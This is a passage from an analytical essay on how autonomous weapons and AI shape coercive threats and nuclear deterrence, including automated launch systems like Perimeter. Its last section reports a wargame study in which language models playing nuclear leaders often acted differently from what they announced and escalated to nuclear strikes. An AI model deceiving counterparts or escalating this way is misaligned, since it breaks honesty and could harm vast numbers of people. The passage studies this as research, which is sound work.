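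Machines can also reduce what a state loses by going to war. If that loss falls from 5 to 2, the state that values the island at 3 gains 1 by fighting, so its threat is no longer a bluff. The rival still can't tell the two states apart, but it no longer needs to, because either would fight. Machines can therefore weaken a signal while making the threat behind it more believable.

| Cost of signal | Cost of war | State that values the island at 10 | State that values it at 3 | What the rival learns from the signal |
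|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | Signals, would fight | Doesn't signal, wouldn't fight | The sender would fight |
| 1 | 5 | Signals, would fight | Signals, wouldn't fight | Nothing, if both always signal |
| 1 | 2 | Signals, would fight | Signals, would fight | Nothing, but it knows that either would fight |

Lower losses in war also end the use of the old signal, because a resolved state that can fight and be left with 8 has no reason to give up 4 on a signal that leaves it with 6. States that care even less about the island can still bluff, though. One that values it at 1.5 still wouldn't fight, but it could bluff by sending the drones. To expose that bluff, a signal would have to make the sender give up between 1.5 and 2.

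These results depend on the state being certain to win. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, a state that values the island at 3 expects to gain only 1.8, so it still wouldn't fight a war that costs 2. The rival might also survive the drones, and the state would then have to decide whether to send troops at the old cost of 5. Fighting with drones has shown only that it values the island at more than 2. Machines therefore make the threat of a small war more believable, but not the threat of a large one.

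The cost to the bluffer is what matters in the example. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, makes the general point that a credible signal has to be costly for a dishonest sender, but not necessarily for an honest one. Sending ten cheap drones can therefore be part of a strong signal if the president who sends them also creates audience costs by promising on television to avenge any attack on them.

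Reich's *Dynamic Screening* challenges the idea that resolved states pay to prove their resolve. Reich argues that a state with good prospects in a war has little reason to spend money avoiding one, so the most resolved states attack early. Moderately resolved states negotiate the longest, and their opponents take continued diplomacy as a sign of hesitation. The example partly supports him, because a resolved state would pay up to 5 to avoid the expensive war but only up to 2 to avoid the cheap one. If he is right, machines that make war cheaper could shorten crises, since more states would have a reason to attack early.

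### Strong states, weak states and equals

Sterbenz and Trager (2019) argue in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that the effect of autonomous weapons depends on whether the opponent can hit back. A state is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the stake, exceeds the cost of war. Most of that cost comes from the damage the enemy does. Autonomous weapons reduce the cost a lot against a weak opponent, but not much against one that can destroy cities.

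Sterbenz and Trager expect signals that require little sacrifice to work against a weak opponent (the last row of the table). The United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without losing a pilot. If a state like that masses drones on a border, the target knows the state would lose very little by using them, and takes the threat seriously. Sterbenz and Trager draw on Fearon's models, in which a convincing signal takes less sacrifice when there is less to lose from war. Older signals, such as putting soldiers in harm's way, would come to look like far too great a sacrifice for the dispute.

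That doesn't make such crises safe. A strong state may start pressing demands it once thought not worth the trouble. Sterbenz and Trager also expect its private diplomacy to carry less weight. A private demand is usually believable because it carries risks, such as prompting the other side to arm itself or look for allies, but a very strong state has little to fear from either. It may therefore rely more on its reputation, and fight over small things so that others believe it next time. A state that values an islet at 1 wouldn't normally fight a war over it in which it expected to lose 2, but it would if backing down also damaged its reputation by 1.5. The weaker state may reason the same way, which makes war more likely.

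When two states are equally matched, the machines reduce what a state loses by sending forces abroad but not what it would lose in a war, because enough missiles will always get through. This is the middle row of the table, where the signal becomes weaker and the threat no more believable. Sterbenz and Trager give two nuclear powers as the extreme case. Deploying inexpensive drones would be almost no evidence that a government is willing to risk nuclear war. Exposing soldiers would still be evidence, and it might be stronger evidence than before, since the government would have chosen to risk lives when it could have sent machines.

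They also distinguish buying weapons from deploying them. Autonomous weapons are expensive to develop but cheap to deploy. A state that builds 10,000 of them shows that it cares about its power in general, but sending 100 of them to a particular island shows little about how much it wants the island. This fits Quek's experiments, in which low sunk costs did not make threats more believable.

*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* is purely theoretical, and Sterbenz and Trager ask others to look for evidence. The paper's distinction between equal and unequal rivals is still the most useful idea in this literature, because it explains how signals that put little at risk could work in one crisis and fail in another. It may apply less neatly now than in 2019. Sterbenz and Trager had in mind American drones over countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, which could do little in return. Since then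 Ukraine has used cheap drones to destroy bombers deep inside Russia, so a weaker state can now do damage that it once couldn't.

### What foreign officers told Zegart

Zegart went further than Sterbenz and Trager and argued that cheap threats may be more credible than expensive ones. Between 2015 and 2017 she surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers who were taking classes at two American military colleges, the National Defense University and the Naval War College. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the results challenged the belief that high-cost threats are the best way to show resolve. (The 259 Americans in CNAS's survey were a different group.)

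Her main argument is that as wars grow longer, resolve becomes "more about sustaining than initiating action". Suppose a campaign with ground troops costs 1 a month. A state that values the stake at 10 would fight for at most ten months, so a rival that can hold out for a year has reason to resist. If drones cut the cost to 0.2 a month, the same state could continue for 50 months, and even a state that values the stake at 3 could continue for 15. The rival now expects either state to outlast it. As in the island example, the threat is more believable, but the rival learns less from it about how much the sender cares.

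Zegart adds that drones can make punishment more certain. A leader who expects a drone to find him may give in to a threat of limited force that he would have ignored if he had a better chance of escaping. This advantage comes from the weapon's accuracy and doesn't require the sender to prove its resolve.

The survey is useful because it questioned professionals, while many studies of this kind rely on students or the general public. But the officers gave their opinions in peacetime and did not have to decide whether to give in to a real threat. Countries usually send officers to American colleges when they are on fairly good terms with Washington, so the sample is probably a poor guide to how officers in China, Russia or North Korea would react. An officer may also find a drone threat credible only because drones are cheap to use, which would not show how willing the officer thinks the sender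 is to fight a bigger war.

Zegart's argument is also limited to states with armed drones threatening states and groups without them. She had in mind advanced uncrewed jets still in development, not small quadcopters or the Predator and Reaper drones then in use. So her survey doesn't contradict what Sterbenz and Trager say about equals. They agree with her that low-cost war makes threats credible, but expect states to keep sending costly signals, though at a lower cost.

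Drones are an imperfect stand-in for AI here too. Zegart's drones could have a remote pilot, and Sterbenz and Trager support claims about autonomous weapons with casualty figures from remotely piloted ones. Drones are a reasonable substitute for studying cost, though autonomy might lower the cost further by letting one operator supervise many aircraft. They are a much worse substitute when the signal depends on control, because a remotely piloted drone attacks only when a person makes it.

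### What players did in RAND's wargame

RAND tested autonomous weapons more directly in a wargame published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The designer Yuna Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game was set in a future where China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems.

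In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, an American cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier was followed by a large Japanese and American exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan and the United States set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched at first, then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players were baffled and saw no point in the blockade, which failed.

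China then let its submarines attack shipping. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and when Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, it shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at both fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

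Wong and her colleagues had wondered beforehand whether anybody would care if robots destroyed one another. The first deaths, she said, "really raised the temperature". RAND concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. The order of moves is consistent with this. China's team attacked an uncrewed cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft before anyone had died, perhaps because these seemed low-risk targets. But the machines still had some value as a warning line, since their loss persuaded Japan and the United States to sink the submarine.

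RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. This could be true even though it seems to conflict with the finding about deterrence. An ally might judge a commitment by the whole force its protector keeps nearby, while an attacker considers what would happen if one particular ship sank. A government could then reassure its allies with uncrewed ships and still tempt its opponent to sink one.

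Players on both sides also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, a signal with no equivalent among soldiers. Switching a ship's defences to fully autonomous takes almost no effort, so any strength the signal has must come from giving up control. The signal is weak if the crew can switch the system back a minute later, and the opponent can't see the setting unless someone announces it. China's players didn't react to the exercise, which could mean that they were deterred or that they were unimpressed, and one game isn't enough to tell which.

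The mix of people and machines seems to have mattered as much as the number of machines. Japan and the United States mostly had people making decisions and machines in the line of fire, which RAND considered less likely to escalate. China left more decisions to AI and had more people in the line of fire, which RAND considered the most dangerous arrangement. But the safer arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves. If that result holds up, a state that makes its forces less likely to start a war could also find it harder to use them to coerce others.

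A single exploratory game is weak evidence. RAND did not run the same crisis with crewed ships and aircraft, so nobody knows whether China's team would have been more careful. The systems were imaginary and the players could not get hurt. A proper test would repeat one crisis many times and change only whether the forces at risk had crews, much as Leys recommended in 2018. Lin-Greenberg's wargames came close, but his players decided how to respond after losing an aircraft, not whether to attack one.

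### Can a machine be a tripwire?

A tripwire force is a small group of soldiers stationed where an invader would have to fight them. It can't stop the invasion, but the soldiers' deaths are supposed to bring the rest of the army into the war. Schelling wrote of American troops abroad that "they can die heroically, dramatically", in a way that guarantees the action can't stop there.

With the numbers from the island example, a state that values an ally's territory at 3 would not defend it if it would lose 5 in the war. But if the invader kills the state's soldiers and its leader would lose 3 in support at home by not responding, fighting leaves the state 2 worse off and doing nothing leaves it 3 worse off, so it fights. If the invader destroys only machines and voters don't mind, the state loses nothing by staying out, so it does. In this case, soldiers tie the leader's hands in a way that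 machines would not.

Leys imagines Congress urging the Pentagon to replace American troops on the border between North and South Korea with robotic sentries. Even if the robots fought just as well, South Korea might trust the American commitment less and build up its own forces, possibly with nuclear weapons. He contrasts the public outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted response when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. The comparison is only suggestive, since the incidents also involved different countries. Leys also says that machines could slightly strengthen a commitment if they fight beside soldiers instead of replacing them, because the soldiers are still at risk and the whole force is more effective.

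The argument against uncrewed tripwires assumes that crewed ones work. Reiter and Poast's *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) disputes this and argues that troops meant to deter should be able to shift the local balance of power on their own. In *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, Reiter and Poast call militarily inconsequential forces "surprisingly ineffective" at deterring aggression. If they are right, replacing a few hundred soldiers with machines sacrifices little deterrence, and the machines could deter better if they were strong enough to slow an invasion. Suppose a state values a stake at 10 and the harm it would suffer in a war at 5. With an even chance of winning, it gains nothing on average by fighting. If machines raise that chance to 80 per cent, it gains 3 on average, so its threat to fight becomes believable even if none of its soldiers have been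 killed.

NATO is now making roughly this change on its eastern border. Murray told Defense News that the alliance had moved away from the tripwire towards "deterrence by punishment and denial". Its plan includes a zone where only uncrewed systems operate. Sensors there would detect Russian forces, attack drones would disrupt them, and longer-range weapons would destroy those that remained. Planners are still working out how deep the zone should be. In Ukraine, the comparable area can extend 15 km or more from the front line.

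Rosenberg told Manea that the zone supplements the multinational forces already stationed near the border and is meant to preserve them for jobs machines do badly, such as taking ground. "We can replace drones", he said, but replacing a NATO soldier is very difficult. He also expects frontline allies such as Poland, Finland and the Baltic states to run most of the zone, not the United States. A large invasion would therefore still meet soldiers from several countries. But a small Russian force that stopped a few kilometres inside the zone might destroy a lot of equipment without killing anyone from NATO, especially Americans.

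Whether the zone would deter such an attack depends on whether its weapons would fire. General Thomas Lowin, NATO's deputy chief of staff for operations, said in January 2026 that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility", according to SpaceWar. Another NATO general, Chris Gent, told Defense News that member states still have different rules about letting autonomous sensors trigger weapons. Russia could count on that disagreement to delay a response. Governments would find it hard to delay if their soldiers were under fire, but they could hesitate longer if they were losing only machines.

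The allies could narrow that room by agreeing on common rules for opening fire and telling Russia what they are, or by keeping some soldiers close to the border. They could also let the machines fire without human approval. That would give Russia less chance to exploit allied hesitation, but a faulty sensor could start the fighting before any government had decided to fight.

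## Can a state gain by handing its nuclear threat to a machine?

A nuclear state or alliance, such as NATO on its border with Russia, could let a computer launch weapons without human approval. Opponents might doubt that its leaders would ever order a launch, but that doubt would matter less if the computer didn't need their order.

### Why a leader might want less control

If a nuclear attack has destroyed most of a country's cities, its leader has little to gain by retaliating, because retaliation won't bring the cities back and may provoke further attacks on whatever is left. A rival who expects the leader to reason this way may attack even if the country's submarines are impossible to find.

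Nuclear threats over smaller stakes are even harder to believe. Say an invader has seized territory that it values at 10. It threatens to start a nuclear war, in which it would lose 100, if anyone tries to take the territory back. If an opponent counterattacks, the invader can give up the territory and lose 10, or carry out its threat and lose 100. The opponent knows the invader would rather lose 10, so it ignores the threat. A machine that launches automatically takes that choice away from the invader. Suppose the opponent also values the territory at 10 and would also lose 100 in a nuclear war. It should now counterattack only if it thinks the chance of a launch is below about 9 per cent (1 in 11).

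*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) treats automation as an extreme form of tying hands. It compares a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Leaders can also raise the risk by putting missiles on high alert or letting junior officers launch them, but a person still has to decide to fire.

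Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would start a war under conditions announced in advance. Johnson (2023) explains in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that the more automatic the box is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions", but that it also "automatically engulfs us both in war" if the announced conditions ever arise by mistake.

Johnson adds that people often take revenge even when it brings them no benefit. A leader whose country has just lost its cities might well retaliate out of anger, and attackers know this. Automation therefore probably adds little credibility to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack. It could add much more to a threat over a small territory, because a leader would be far more likely to back down from carrying it out.

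### What Perimeter automates

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, is the closest any country is known to have come to such a machine. Pavel Podvig's *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) explains how it fits into the wider command system. When sensors detect an attack, the leaders can issue a preliminary command, which launches nothing but allows command posts to send a launch order later. If a command post then loses contact with the leaders and has confirmed the attack, for example by detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, it can issue the launch order on its own. Perimeter is one way of delivering that order. Its rockets broadcast the order by radio as they fly across the country, and the surviving silo missiles launch without any action by their crews.

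Accounts differ on how much people have to do. The American analyst Bruce Blair revealed the system in a newspaper article, describing a November 1984 test in which one of these rockets relayed a launch order to a distant missile. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that a small team carried out some mechanical steps and the rest was "totally automated". His source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. According to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post kept the final decision.

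Soviet officials did consider removing those people. In one early design, the rockets would have launched unless they received an order to stop within a set time. The planners dropped it because they might have been unable to stop the launch (The Insider, *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*, 2026). A 1985 Communist Party memorandum said that another proposal, for fully automatic retaliation, had received too little attention. The leadership would have switched the system to automatic in a crisis and officially told the adversary that it had done so. This is almost exactly Schelling's black box, but there is no documentary evidence that the Soviet Union ever used it.

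The dispute resumed in September 2026, when three news organisations published an investigation of a command bunker under a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) presented the work there as a revival of the Dead Hand. Podvig, whom one of the organisations had interviewed, replied that Russia had never switched the system off. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the upgrade, has written that the system can now retaliate in an "automatic" mode, with no further human decision once the leadership has activated it.

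Podvig points out that this capability existed in the 1980s. He also doubts it matters much whether an officer sees a red light and turns a key or the signal turns the key directly. But one of his examples suggests it can matter. Soviet missile forces headquarters once sent out a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division raised its readiness. The others recognised the error, which a circuit would not have done.

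Perimeter is poor evidence that automation makes threats believable, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, recalls the scene in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* in which an adviser explains that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it. In an account from the magazine *Wired*, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two people who worked on Perimeter, including Yarynich, said its purpose was instead to restrain Soviet leaders. With retaliation guaranteed, they said, leaders would no longer have to fire on an uncertain warning for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. An earlier post on Podvig's blog, by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), likewise describes waiting for confirmed explosions as insurance against an accidental launch.

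Russia now talks about Perimeter more openly. In September 2026 the military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok told the state news site Vesti that an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by paralysing Russia's leadership, but that this would "never" happen because of Perimeter (Tyulyubaeva, 2026). That is a deterrent message, but it concerns a nuclear attack on Russia, and people already find it fairly easy to believe that Russia would retaliate for that.

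### The call for an American version

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) feared that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could leave a president six minutes or less to decide. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose from responses the president had approved in advance, and order the launch.

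Lowther and McGiffin also listed three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first if intelligence showed an attack was imminent, or place weapons close to its rivals so that they faced the same time pressure and agreed to arms control. They admitted that AI was "no panacea".

Unlike Perimeter, their system would have acted on its own assessment of incoming weapons. It could therefore have fired before any weapon exploded, removing the main Soviet safeguard against false alarms.

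O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the new weapons did not shorten warning as much as Lowther and McGiffin feared. Over a long distance, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon underwater vehicle can threaten ports but can't reach a command base in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien also warned that in a crisis an enemy would attack sensors and feed them false data, whereas a program playing Go always receives the correct positions of the pieces. He preferred mobile command posts, sealed orders for submarine captains, as in Britain, and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight.

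Horowitz told Field that the United States was unlikely to build such a system because it is confident in its second-strike force. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former White House official Chris McGuire said he thinks Russia automated part of its system because it did not trust its people to carry out a launch order, while the United States is fairly sure its own officers would. American commanders could also retaliate without such a system. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, they had authority to do so if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

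These replies deal well with the danger that an order might never reach the weapons, but they don't address the possibility that a president with plenty of time would choose not to fire. Lowther and McGiffin said little about that either.

### How people responded to an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes people more likely to believe a threat and give in to it. They chose an aggressive threat, which sceptics of nuclear coercion would expect to fail. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

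One group of respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Another read that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the second group also read that intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A third group read about a vaguer threat, which was less credible and less effective than the explicit ones.

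| Study | Respondents | Believed chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 British adults | 12.3 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed crossing it with automation, 10.9% without |
| 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 British adults | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but not significantly |
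| 3, October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament (MPs) | About 39% in both cases | Support about 9 points lower with automation |

In the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether a computer or Putin would make the final decision. The original wording made the contrast unusually stark, and a real system might have an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the evidence that it made them back down was weaker. Even in the first study, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents supported crossing the line.

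Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia, support more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. The first study found no significant effect on any of these. Most respondents already saw Russia as a serious threat and few wanted to disarm, so there was little room for their views to change.

MPs backed down more often when a computer controlled the threat, even though they didn't think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less certain of their estimate because the technology was new and nobody can reason with a computer, so some chose the option that avoided the worst outcome. They may also have thought voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to an unprecedented automated threat. Johnson similarly argues that a leader may lose less face by backing down from a danger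 that no longer depends on the other side's resolve.

Uncertainty about the chance of a launch explains the result only if MPs dislike that uncertainty as well as the danger itself. Suppose one MP is sure that the chance is 39 per cent, while another thinks it could equally well be 9 or 69 per cent. The second MP's average estimate is also 39 per cent, so an MP who simply weighed the expected losses would make the same choice in both cases. MPs may also have expected an automated attack to be larger or harder to stop. They were asked only about the chance that at least one nuclear weapon would be launched, so their answers don't show how many they expected to follow.

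The MP result also rests on few people, since nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs. Each MP read both versions in random order, which makes small effects easier to detect but also makes it obvious what the researchers were comparing. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this design, but they describe their own evidence as "somewhat inconsistent".

### Would a real opponent believe it?

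In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might be unable to confirm that such a system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in a follow-up article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, that a state would be unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation helps states win crises, they also have a reason to claim that they have automated when they haven't.

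The announcement alone is therefore weak evidence of resolve, because an unresolved state can make it as easily as a resolved one. Switching the system on risks an accidental nuclear war, but a state that only pretends to switch it on avoids that risk, and its opponent can't tell the difference.

A test like the one in 1984 would show that the rockets worked, but not that the computer was in control during a crisis or that nobody could turn it off. Spies or intercepted messages might reveal more. A leader could also announce the system publicly, which would make it embarrassing to be caught bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim would be easier to believe from a desperate leader who was losing a war, or from an autocrat who distrusted the army. Opponents would be more sceptical of a claim from a leader whose earlier bluff had been exposed.

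They argue that even a modest chance that the claim is true might make opponents consider backing down. That is plausible, but the effect would probably be smaller than if opponents were certain. If the 12.3-point increase in the first study shrank in proportion to belief, respondents who saw a 25 per cent chance that the system was on would raise their estimate of a launch by only about three points.

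Leaders also dislike giving up control, and opponents know it. The Soviet planners rejected a system they might be unable to stop, even though they feared an attack that would wipe out their leadership. An off switch would make automation much safer, but it would give the leader back the choice that automation was supposed to remove. The threat might still be somewhat more believable than before, because the leader would have to act in time to prevent a war rather than act to start one.

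Choosing the trigger is also difficult. In the Estonian scenario, the trigger is a missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, so NATO could try sending ground troops or artillery instead. Russia could widen the trigger to cover any military movement, but then an ordinary exercise might set it off.

### Backing down has to bring safety

Automation can also make an opponent doubt that complying would bring safety, as Lonergan suggested. RUSI's *Reassurance in the Age of AI* quotes Schelling's remark that "One more step and I shoot" deters only when combined with "And if you stop, I won't". A machine that might fire by mistake makes the promise not to shoot harder to believe.

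The first study by Schwartz and Horowitz shows a sign of this problem. Automation raised people's estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised their estimate of the chance of mistaken use by over 13 points if NATO respected the line. Suppose people had put these chances at 40 and 10 per cent with Putin in control, so that backing down cut the risk by 30 points. With automation, the chances would be about 52 and 23 per cent, and backing down would cut the risk by only 29 points. On these numbers, automation made the situation more frightening but gave NATO no extra reason to back down.

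Respondents in that study still became more opposed to crossing the line. They may have reacted to the overall danger without comparing the two risks, or thought an accident was more likely once fighting started. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to back down. That makes most sense if backing down gets the machine switched off. The MPs did not see a significantly higher risk of accidents with automation, possibly because they expected a government to test such a system thoroughly.

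In the scenario, Russia would have to keep the system on for as long as NATO might try to free Estonia. If the chance of a false trigger were one in 1,000 each day, it would add up to about 3 per cent over 30 days and 31 per cent over a year. Russia would share that risk, since NATO's nuclear powers could retaliate.

In principle, a machine could also make the promise of safety more believable, because its conditions for firing wouldn't become more demanding after the other side gave in. But the opponent can't inspect the program, and the leader who installed it could still order an attack by hand, so automation can commit a state to fire without committing it to hold back.

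### When both drivers throw away the wheel

So far we have considered only one side automating. Now suppose two nuclear states are in a crisis, and each can stand firm or give way. If only one stands firm, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both give way, neither gains or loses anything. If both stand firm, they fight a nuclear war and each loses 100. With people in control, there is an equilibrium in which each stands firm 10 per cent of the time. The chance of war is then 1 per cent, and each state loses 1 on average.

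Before the crisis, each state can install a machine that always stands firm. A state that knows it faces such a machine gives way, unless it has installed one too. The table shows A's average result, then B's.

| | B keeps people in control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in control | −1, −1 | −10, 10 |
| A automates | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If B keeps people in control, A gains 10 if it automates and loses 1 if it doesn't. The same is true for B if A keeps people in control. But if both automate, war is certain, because neither machine can give way.

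A state that sees its rival automate first should keep people in control, since losing 10 is better than losing 100. Each state therefore has a reason to automate quickly and announce its system first, which leaves less time for testing. The worst case is when both decide at about the same time, or when one keeps its machine secret.

If neither state can see the other's decision, there is an equilibrium in which each automates about 11 per cent of the time. Both automate, and so go to war, in 1.2 per cent of crises. In another 0.8 per cent, neither automates but they go to war anyway. The total chance of war is about 2 per cent, twice what it was without the machines. Although each state would automate only to gain an advantage, having the option leaves both worse off, with an average loss of about 2 each instead of 1.

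If two machines launch only in response to an attack, peace could last indefinitely as long as neither launches by mistake. But if each had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false launch every day, the chance of at least one false launch during a 30-day crisis would be about 6 per cent, and the other machine would retaliate before anyone could find out what had happened. Johnson expects future crises to resemble games of chicken with several players, which would add machines and give outsiders more ways to set one off.

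Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a legally binding ban on automated launch, which would go further than the pledges of human control that some nuclear states have made. They accept that compliance might be impossible to verify, which is a serious weakness because in the example a state gains most from automating when its rival has kept its promise not to. They also suggest threatening sanctions against any state caught building an automated launch system, and strengthening second-strike forces so that fewer governments want such a system for protection. Stronger forces would do less to discourage a state that wanted to automate a threat like the one over Estonia, so Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO to practise its response in wargames.

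## What happens when AI reads, sends or fakes the signals?

AI can shape what leaders believe about one another even if no leader lets a machine launch weapons. It could use troop movements, speeches and intercepted messages to estimate how hard an opponent would fight. It could also advise a government on which threats to make, or be used to forge threats that the government never made.

### Estimating an opponent's resolve

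Better estimates of resolve should make bargaining fail less often, because wars can start when one side demands more than the other will give up. Suppose a state and its rival dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each has an even chance of winning a war. A resolved rival would lose 10 by fighting, so it expects 40 from war. An unresolved rival would lose 40, so it expects only 10. The state can demand 60, which either rival would concede, or 90, which only the unresolved one would. If the state would also lose 10 by fighting and thinks the rival is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved, demanding 90 is worth 65 on average, compared with a certain 60. The state therefore demands 90, which leads to war half the time.

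If the state now has a program that recognises the rival's type 90 per cent of the time, the state demands 60 when the program reports a resolved rival and 90 when it reports an unresolved one. War breaks out only when the program mistakes a resolved rival for an unresolved one, so the chance of war falls from 50 to 5 per cent.

The same program can also cause wars by making a cautious state bolder. If the state had started out 70 per cent sure that its rival was resolved, then without the program it would have demanded 60 and avoided war. With the program, it demands 90 whenever the report is "unresolved". Some of those reports are wrong, so the chance of war rises from zero to 7 per cent. The state still does better on average, so it has reason to use the program.

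A rival that knows about the program can also manipulate the program's input. Software trained on past crises may rely on signs that happened to accompany resolve, such as busy radio traffic, and these can be easy to imitate. If unresolved rivals learned to look resolved 90 per cent of the time, the program's reports would be useless, and the chance of war in the first example would return to 50 per cent. Programmers could make imitation harder by designing the software to detect expenses and risks that a bluffer would avoid.

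Each side will probably have its own program, and the two programs may give different predictions of who would back down. In the earlier example, which treats a nuclear crisis as a game of chicken, a side does better by standing firm if the chance that the other side will also stand firm is below 10 per cent. If each side's program estimates that chance at 5 per cent, both sides stand firm and war is certain.

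### One troop movement, two readings

Country A might move 20,000 troops to its border to show country B that it would defend an ally. To make the signal more convincing, A might also cancel leave and send field hospitals, an expense that a bluffer would rather avoid. But B's software was trained on past invasions, in which armies did the same. If the software treats such a movement as five times as likely before an attack as at other times, B's estimate of the chance that A is planning an attack should rise from, say, 10 per cent to about 36 per cent.

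A's officers had tested the plan on their own software, which learned mainly from exercises and shows of force. It treated the movement as only 1.25 times as likely before an attack as otherwise, so it predicted that B's estimate would rise to about 12 per cent. B mobilises at 25 per cent, so A expected no reaction. When B does mobilise, A thinks the move is unprovoked. If A also began with a 10 per cent suspicion, and gives B's mobilisation the same weight that B gave A's movement, A now sees a 36 per cent chance of attack as well, although neither country had planned one.

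The details that made the signal costly also made it look like an invasion. A could have deployed without the equipment that only an attacker would need, and told B about the deployment in advance. It could also have tested the plan on software trained the way B's probably was.

### Language models in charge of a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. Twelve games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the other nine could run to 40.

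On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they would do, and then privately chose an action. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. He counted an action as matching the announcement if their numbers were within 50 points of each other. Players could see what their opponent had announced and done over the previous five turns, and the worst surprises stayed visible for longer.

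| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than announced | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the announcement | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents' ratings of its recent signals as "highly credible" | 51% | 52% | 21% |

The ratings roughly followed the models' overall honesty, but did not reflect when a model was likely to be dishonest. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the scale, it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see the record but did not adapt. Payne calls Claude's behaviour a sophisticated strategy, but some of the pattern may come from how he seems to have grouped the turns, by what Claude did rather than what it announced. A turn on which a player goes much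 further than announced is more likely to end up in a higher group, even if the player has no strategy.

GPT-5.2 gained a reputation for restraint. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline, where it escalated much further. In one of these, it announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through and predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes. A rule that randomly simulated accidents then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.

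Payne's record shows that GPT-5.2 had announced exactly the strikes it chose, although he describes the episode as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. Gemini could not have acted on the warning, because players saw each announcement only on the following turn, along with the action. The announcements therefore show how far a player keeps its word, but not how an opponent responds to a threat before it is carried out. In a real crisis, a threat usually comes before the action and leaves some time to respond.

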